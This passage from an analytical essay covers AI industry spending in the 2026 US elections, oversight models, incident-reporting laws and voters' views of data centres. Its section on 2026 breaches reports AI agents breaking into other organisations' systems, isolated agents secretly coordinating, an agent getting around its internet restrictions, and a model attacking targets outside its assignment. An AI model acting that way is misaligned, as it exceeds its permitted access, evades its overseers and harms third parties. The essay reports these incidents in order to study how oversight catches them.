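
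Leading the Future put much of its money into primaries for seats that one party was almost sure to win. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* named three such contests, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, where outside money could decide the result. Primary candidates share a party label and many are little known, so advertising can matter more than in November, when most voters choose by party.

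### The defeat of Alex Bores

The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he lost.

Micah Lasher won, leading Bores 39% to 35% when most of the votes were in (Jewish Insider, *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race*, 2026). The retiring congressman and the governor had endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Much of the campaign was about Israel. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a halt to building data centres (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). On election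 night he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026).

The seat went to another supporter of regulation. A lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash almost won him the seat. If so, Leading the Future repeated General Motors' mistake with Nader. But the lawyer has an interest in saying this, and Public First's $15 million could explain much of his rise in the polls.

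Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that spending like the $8 million of hostile advertising against Bores is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator in another state who saw it might decide not to propose a similar bill, and that decision would not show up in any election result. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California, won House seats with Public First's help, which is some evidence against this deterrent effect. However, both had already taken their positions, so their victories do not show how many others stayed quiet.

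### Why the win records prove little

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races for Congress, with two still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that most of Leading the Future's choices in the general election were in safe seats, so its record is less impressive than if it had chosen seats at random.

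Suppose 40 of the network's 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help, and the other 8 each had a 50% chance. On average, about 43 would win if the network spent nothing. If its money raised the chance in each close race to 60%, the expected total would rise by less than one seat. A record of 41 wins is therefore consistent with the money having a large effect, a small effect or no effect.

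Its defeats in close races prove just as little. Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost by about four points to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans that Leading the Future had backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost, while Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in Florida, won. These results fit a year in which Democrats made large gains everywhere. The money for Graham also arrived in the final weeks, as her seat began to look vulnerable, so it was probably more a response to her trouble than a cause of it.

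The networks' spending is better evidence. By late October they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, although Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested in July that the heaviest spending might still lie ahead. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

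Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future said instead that money does more in primaries, where it can make candidates known and influence their approach to AI. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* adds that the network plans to spend again in 2028, so the unspent money fits either explanation. Its donors' reactions are clearer evidence for Culpepper's argument. Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million after his own employees protested about the Bores race, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

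Publicity thus made the money less welcome. But the industry may not need to win elections to get much of what it wants, because it is easier to stop a law than to pass one. An American bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. But donations do not guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

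### Police patrols and fire alarms

Between elections, politicians also learn about harm from complaints. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) replied to critics who thought the American Congress neglected its supervision of government agencies. They compared police-patrol oversight, in which legislators routinely inspect agencies, with fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators give citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions and complain, and then respond to the complaints. They argued that legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms. Inspectors see only a sample of what an agency does and may spend time on matters that bother nobody, whereas complaints lead legislators directly to voters who want help and will be grateful for it.

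The home-care mistake supports their argument. It affected 400 people, so an inspector who checked 1,000 of the ministry's two million decisions at random would have only an 18% chance of picking even one of their cases, while a complaints office would hear about the mistake the same week.

By contrast, the stricter definition of disability is easier to detect through inspections than through complaints. The 60,000 people a year whose claims would have succeeded five years earlier do not know it, so none of them complains. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 30 such cases, and an inspector who compared each decision with the old standard would be very unlikely to miss them.

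An alarm also has to be believable. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins (1994) showed in *Learning from Oversight* that legislators can learn from a complaint under much the same conditions that the two later set out for voters who take advice. Fire-alarm oversight therefore works best when victims know they have been harmed, can reach a politician or an organised group, and can convince others.

### Who found the breaches of 2026

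The people who now raise alarms about AI see different parts of it and have different reasons to keep quiet. Staff at AI companies know the most, but they may lose their jobs or shares if they speak out. Outside evaluators see only what a company lets them test. Government security institutes are more independent but still rely largely on companies for access. Journalists need sources inside the companies, and the victims of an attack see only what happened to their own systems.

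In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got into other organisations' computer systems. The table shows who made each event public.

| Event | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations in tests dating back to April | Anthropic, on 30 July |
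| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites during the summer | OpenAI, in September |
| An OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training on 20 September | OpenAI, within five days |

The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune (August 2026). Anadolu Agency (July 2026) covered the Anthropic breaches, and the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India (both September 2026) covered OpenAI's later incidents.

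The Hugging Face case was the only one in which a victim spoke first. Hugging Face had engineers who could recognise an attack and a strong reason to find out who was responsible. The alarm then worked much as McCubbins and Schwartz described. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios.

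The other events became public because the companies responsible for the agents reported them. This is to their credit, but outsiders have no way to know what a less open company has left out. Suppose two companies each have four breaches a year. One searches its records carefully and reports all four, while the other searches less carefully and reports one. A voter or legislator who counts reports would conclude that the careless company is four times as safe.

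Some warnings came from "police patrol" oversight, in which an agency looks for a danger before it has hurt anyone. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on tests of an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web.

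Staff also gave warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up that money made his warning more believable, as Lupia and McCubbins would expect, although he could be sincere and still be wrong.

### Harms without a victim who can complain

A computer break-in happens on a particular date, and the computer's owner wants it to stop. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe has no comparable victim who would object. When a company leaves a post unfilled because software can do the work, the person who would have got the job never learns that it existed. When a minister adopts a draft law written by an AI system, she saves a week, and citizens cannot compare the draft with the law her officials would have written. A voter whose opinion has shifted over many conversations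 with a chatbot thinks she changed her own mind, which may be true.

Some of the people who could notice the harm also benefit from it. The ministry's managers see the number of qualified caseworkers fall each year, but lower spending and faster answers make them look successful. The remaining caseworkers see it too, but when they retire, the ministry loses their memory of how it used to decide cases. People who will need a human decision in twenty years cannot complain today about the loss of caseworkers.

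AI could weaken the alarms themselves. If the ministry used an AI system to sort complaints into categories such as late payment, wrong amount and rude staff, a thousand complaints about refusals that nobody could explain might be scattered among them. Each person would get a polite answer, but no official would learn that they shared a problem.

Trumbull's optimism is most useful here, because scattered interests do sometimes get a sponsor. A disability charity could collect refused claims and compare them, and a lawyers' association might notice that its members now lose appeals they used to win. But these groups would need data that only the ministry has.

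### What reporting and audit laws add

Laws can protect people who raise alarms or require companies to report dangers themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) does both for companies that build the most advanced models. It protects safety employees who report serious dangers, and it requires companies to tell a state agency about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a reporting limit of 72 hours.

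The definitions in California's law fit sudden harms. A loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count. A "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ministry's slow change in who counts as disabled could affect 60,000 people a year without being a single incident, and a ministry that buys an AI system is not a developer.

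Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It helps an employee who can point to a broken law or a serious danger, but a caseworker who reports that the ministry has trained no replacements in six years is describing a lawful staffing decision. To protect that caseworker, Parliament would first have to create a duty that the ministry could breach, such as the minimum of 3,000 qualified staff suggested earlier.

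European law partly addresses this. The EU's AI Act treats systems that decide who gets essential public benefits as high-risk, and public bodies that use them must have people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the first of the act's high-risk duties to December 2027. Once the oversight duty applies, a caseworker could report a breach of it, but the act sets no minimum number of overseers, so a lenient regulator might accept four hundred staff with a few seconds for each claim.

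Audits can catch harms that nobody complains about, provided that auditors have a reason to report what they find. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and re-tested part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

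Six American technology companies agreed in September 2026 to have external auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House, the Associated Press reported. The Gujarat experiment suggests that who chooses and pays those auditors will matter more than the promise to have them.

Auditing the ministry need not be expensive. If deciding a claim by hand takes five hours, re-deciding a random 1,000 claims a year would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time caseworkers. If a national audit office employed them, the minister could not cut their jobs. The office could publish how often their decisions differed from the system's and from the standards of five years earlier. The caseworkers would need experience deciding real claims, and the ministry has fewer people with that experience every year.

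## How voters treated AI in the 2026 United States elections

By the midterm elections of November 2026, Americans had heard many warnings about AI. To judge whether those warnings influenced the vote, it helps to separate people's opinions about AI from its salience, meaning how much weight they give the issue when they vote. A voter can be certain that AI is dangerous and still choose her senator based entirely on the price of petrol.

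### Worried, and unsure whom to trust

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control, about the same share as in August 2025. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, including most Republicans and most Democrats. Three-quarters of Democrats said development was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

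People were much less sure which party would do something about AI. About four in ten trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, so only about four in ten trusted one more than the other. Yet 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. That was reason enough to punish his party, but most people saw no reason to think the Democrats would do better.

The Democrats seem to have had a clearer lead on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point advantage among battleground voters, a figure from Climate Power, which wants candidates to campaign on the subject. In the AP Voter Poll, a much larger survey that Boston 25 News reported, more than two in ten voters said neither party was better on AI in general.

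### Five measures of importance

The share of voters who consider AI an important issue ranges from under 1% to more than half, depending on the poll. The table gives five results reported by the Cato Institute, Reason, Pew Research Center (2026), and Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

| Poll | What voters had to do | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Name the most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% named AI and data centres | Cato Institute |
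| NBC News, October | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centres | Reason |
| Gallup, October | Judge the importance of 11 issues | AI and data centres came 10th | Cato Institute |
| Pew | Say whether each of 16 issues was very important to their vote | 44% said AI was, which put it 11th | Pew Research Center |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Say how much data centres mattered to their vote | 23% said "crucial" and 33% a "major" factor | Nazzaro and Frazin |

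Most of the spread comes from how the question was asked. A voter who can name only one issue names prices and leaves out her second concern, but if she rates each issue separately, she can call all of them very important. The percentages of voters who called each of Pew's 16 issues very important add up to 823, so the average voter chose about eight, and AI's 44 points made up about 5% of the total. If people had picked one of their very important issues at random, AI would have got roughly 5%, not far from NBC's 3%.

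The wording of the questions also matters, because Pew asked about AI in general while the exit poll asked about data centres, which people can oppose without having any view of chatbots. The exit poll also followed a campaign with $173 million of spending on data-centre advertisements, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Some people probably answered a question about how much the issue affected their vote by giving their opinion of it. For example, someone who hates the idea of a data centre next door may call it a major factor in her vote just to express her opposition.

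In the same exit poll that produced the 23% figure, more than half of voters called government corruption crucial, and only slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living. The polling firm SSRS conducted the poll for the Associated Press, NBC, CBS and several other news organisations, so when their reports agree, they count as one piece of evidence.

Many of the people who called the issue "crucial" would have voted Democratic anyway, so their answer doesn't show that it changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republicans.

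### One vote for many issues

The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate explained in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008) why government policy can differ from what most people want. A candidate offers a bundle of positions on many issues, and a voter has only one vote to judge them all.

Suppose 80 of every 100 voters want people, not the AI system, to decide claims at the hypothetical ministry, while 20 prefer the faster system. Most of the 80 care more about taxes, and only 2 would change their vote over claims. The 20 include suppliers' employees and claimants who dread a long wait, and 4 would change their vote over claims. A party that promised human decisions would gain 2 votes and lose 4, so neither party promises them. In a vote on claims alone, human decisions would win 80 to 20.

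Besley and Coate found evidence for this in an earlier study, *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (2003). Voters elect the officials who regulate electricity prices in some American states, and politicians appoint them in others. The elected regulators were more favourable to consumers, because voters choosing a regulator have little else to judge candidates on. Georgia elects its regulators, and in November 2025, after repeated rises in electricity bills, voters there gave two Republican seats on the state's regulatory commission to Democrats.

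### Forty contests out of forty-one

Some Americans were able to vote on data centres separately from other issues. On 3 November 2026, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia. Voters approved five full bans, three of them in Ohio, and twelve partial bans.

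Other counts differ slightly. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* cites a consultancy that found at least 45 measures, FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that voters approved 44, and Reason reports that opponents lost two of the 41 contests. Some of the larger totals may cover the whole year. Chen (2026), in *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion*, gives Ballotpedia's yearly figure as 47 decided measures, of which 46 favoured limits. That implies six earlier votes, all won by opponents. One was in Monterey Park, California, where a ban passed in June by 86% to 14% (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026). The other differences probably reflect early totals and different definitions of a data-centre measure. In every count, opponents won more than 90% of the contests.

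Slade, Stockton and colleagues added up 265,967 votes on the local measures in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* and found that 77% were for restrictions. In the exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. So when the issue stood alone on the ballot, people seem to have voted much as they answered pollsters. But campaigners chose where to propose these measures, so the places that voted were not typical. If 110 million people voted nationally, about one in 400 voted on one of these measures.

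The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where roughly three-quarters of voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. The Straits Times reports that the developer had begun building a data centre there less than a month after residents found out about it in September 2025. The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure, and a councilman said that passing it might have led the developer to take the site out of the town, which would then have lost the taxes. Because the data centre was already going up, Harwood's voters risked losing that revenue while still living with the nuisance, whereas Monterey Park voted before its developers had started building.

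### What defeated the Republicans

The Democrats won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, according to the early count in The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which have many data centres, after campaigning for hard-line data-centre policies, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes. Some commentators concluded that voters had punished the Republicans for supporting the AI industry.

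Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, from sceptic to booster. By the day after the election, 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all House Republicans were boosters. If 80% were boosters and AI made no difference to who lost, at least 13 of the 15 losers would be boosters about 40% of the time. If 60% were, that would happen about 3% of the time.

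Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. Their count leaves out moratorium supporters who lost. Democrats gained about 44 House seats compared with 2024, so most of the gains went to other candidates.

Prices and the president explain the result more easily than AI does. About two-thirds of voters in the AP Voter Poll said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those people voted Democratic. These Democratic voters made up about 53% of the electorate, enough for a national majority even if nobody had voted on AI. People who dislike a president are also quicker to say he has damaged the economy, so the figure exaggerates how many votes prices moved. But CBS News (2026) also calls the election a referendum on Trump, and says that more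 voters than two years earlier felt their finances had got worse.

Data centres could still have decided individual races. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by 50% to 45.1%. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers". Husted had championed data centres as lieutenant governor, but later introduced a bill to protect households from the higher electricity rates the centres can cause, MPR News (2026) reports. About 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. For the issue to account for Brown's whole lead, about one in 22 of those voters would have had to switch from Husted to Brown because of it. That is possible, but nobody has shown it happened. Ohio's 55% was also no higher than the 56% in the national exit poll, although the state had one of the few Senate races with heavy advertising on data centres.

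In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opinion turned, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but the campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and beat him. About 57% of Texas voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. About eight in ten also said inflation had caused them moderate or severe hardship. Two-thirds of voters in the Senate race thought the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, lacked the character for the job.

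A survey of 1,000 adults in August gives some support to the view that data centres moved votes. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. The survey cannot show whether the opposition or the voting intention came first, a problem Key also had with his switchers. Democrats may have come to oppose data centres because their candidates did.

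Reason, citing one person's analysis posted on X, reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Candidates may have raised the subject more often in harder races, which would make their results look worse even if the advertisements helped. Reason suggests instead that both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats could not stand out by opposing them. Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) supports this with a Washington Post analysis, which found that candidates' online posts about data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026, with Republicans more negative than Democrats. In Wyoming, a Republican won his party's House primary after promising to "stop data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

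If Reason is right, the threat of punishment worked before anyone voted. Abbott, Husted and many other Republicans changed their positions during the campaign, when they could still hope to gain from it. Comparing the winners' votes with the losers' would miss that effect.

### A nuisance with an address

The politicians who changed course did so over data centres. In the August survey, 65% of people opposed a data centre in their community, and the researchers asked for their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage, such as the loss of water, came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Even if those are shares of everyone surveyed, not just opponents, only about one opponent in five gave that reason.

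Data centres meet Arnold's conditions for tracing a harm to someone on the ballot far better than anything at the ministry does. Neighbours notice the harm, and somebody has to approve a permit for each data centre. The clearest case is New Jersey's 2nd district, where the Republican Jeff Van Drew won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by 3 in 2026. A developer had called his support "critical" to a data centre in the district, its investors had given money to his campaign, and hundreds of residents had gone to public meetings to oppose it. Van Drew withdrew his support, but his opponent still attacked him over it. Estimating how much of the 20-point swing was due to the data centre would require a comparison with similar districts without one.

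Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as rising energy prices. He may be partly right. In the exit poll, 58% of Ohio voters agreed that AI would hurt society, and people may mention water to pollsters because it is easier to put into words than a fear of AI. But fear of AI getting out of control was about as common in August 2025, when hardly anyone treated data centres as an election issue. The difference by the election was that more people expected a data centre near them or blamed one for their bills.

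A politician could also meet most of the objections to data centres without changing anything about AI, by requiring the centres to pay for their own electricity, recycle their water and stay a mile from the nearest house. The computers inside would still decide claims. A town that bans data centres may only send them elsewhere. The Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. The results are therefore good evidence that voters can punish a local nuisance, but weak evidence that they would punish a loss of control.

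### South Korea and Britain

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In South Korea's presidential election that June, the two main candidates competed to promise more money for AI, and the winner, Lee Jae-myung, proposed investing about 100 trillion won. Voters worried about AI could not choose between the two candidates on that issue.

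In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of British respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It had also promised to remove planning barriers to new data centres, so anyone who voted Labour for the first promise also voted for the second. Labour won by a landslide in a campaign about living costs and the health service. By the end of 2025, its government was making it easier to build data centres but had not introduced a bill with the binding rules. Few voters had chosen Labour because of AI, so the delay put few votes at risk.

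### What the winners have done so far

American winners have mostly made pledges, because new governors and the new Congress do not take office until January 2027. Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium on data-centre projects in Texas until the state writes more thorough rules. Some Democrats in Congress have asked for hearings or restrictions on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders has cited the local results in calling for a national ban on data centres.

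President Trump, whom most voters blamed, was not on the ballot and can veto any bill until January 2029. On the early count, the Democrats are 31 House seats and 13 Senate seats short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. The Cato Institute expects AI policy to stall in Washington and move to the states, where legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills over the last two sessions. Bonatesta reports that Democrats will control a majority of state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010.

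The local bans may have quicker effects, but they do little for people who already live beside a data centre. New Jersey's environmental regulator had fined the developers in Van Drew's former district $1.1 million for running gas generators without permits, and told them to apply for them or stop by 6 November. The developers are contesting the fine. The New Republic reported after the election that they had kept the generators running and that neighbours said the noise was worse than ever.
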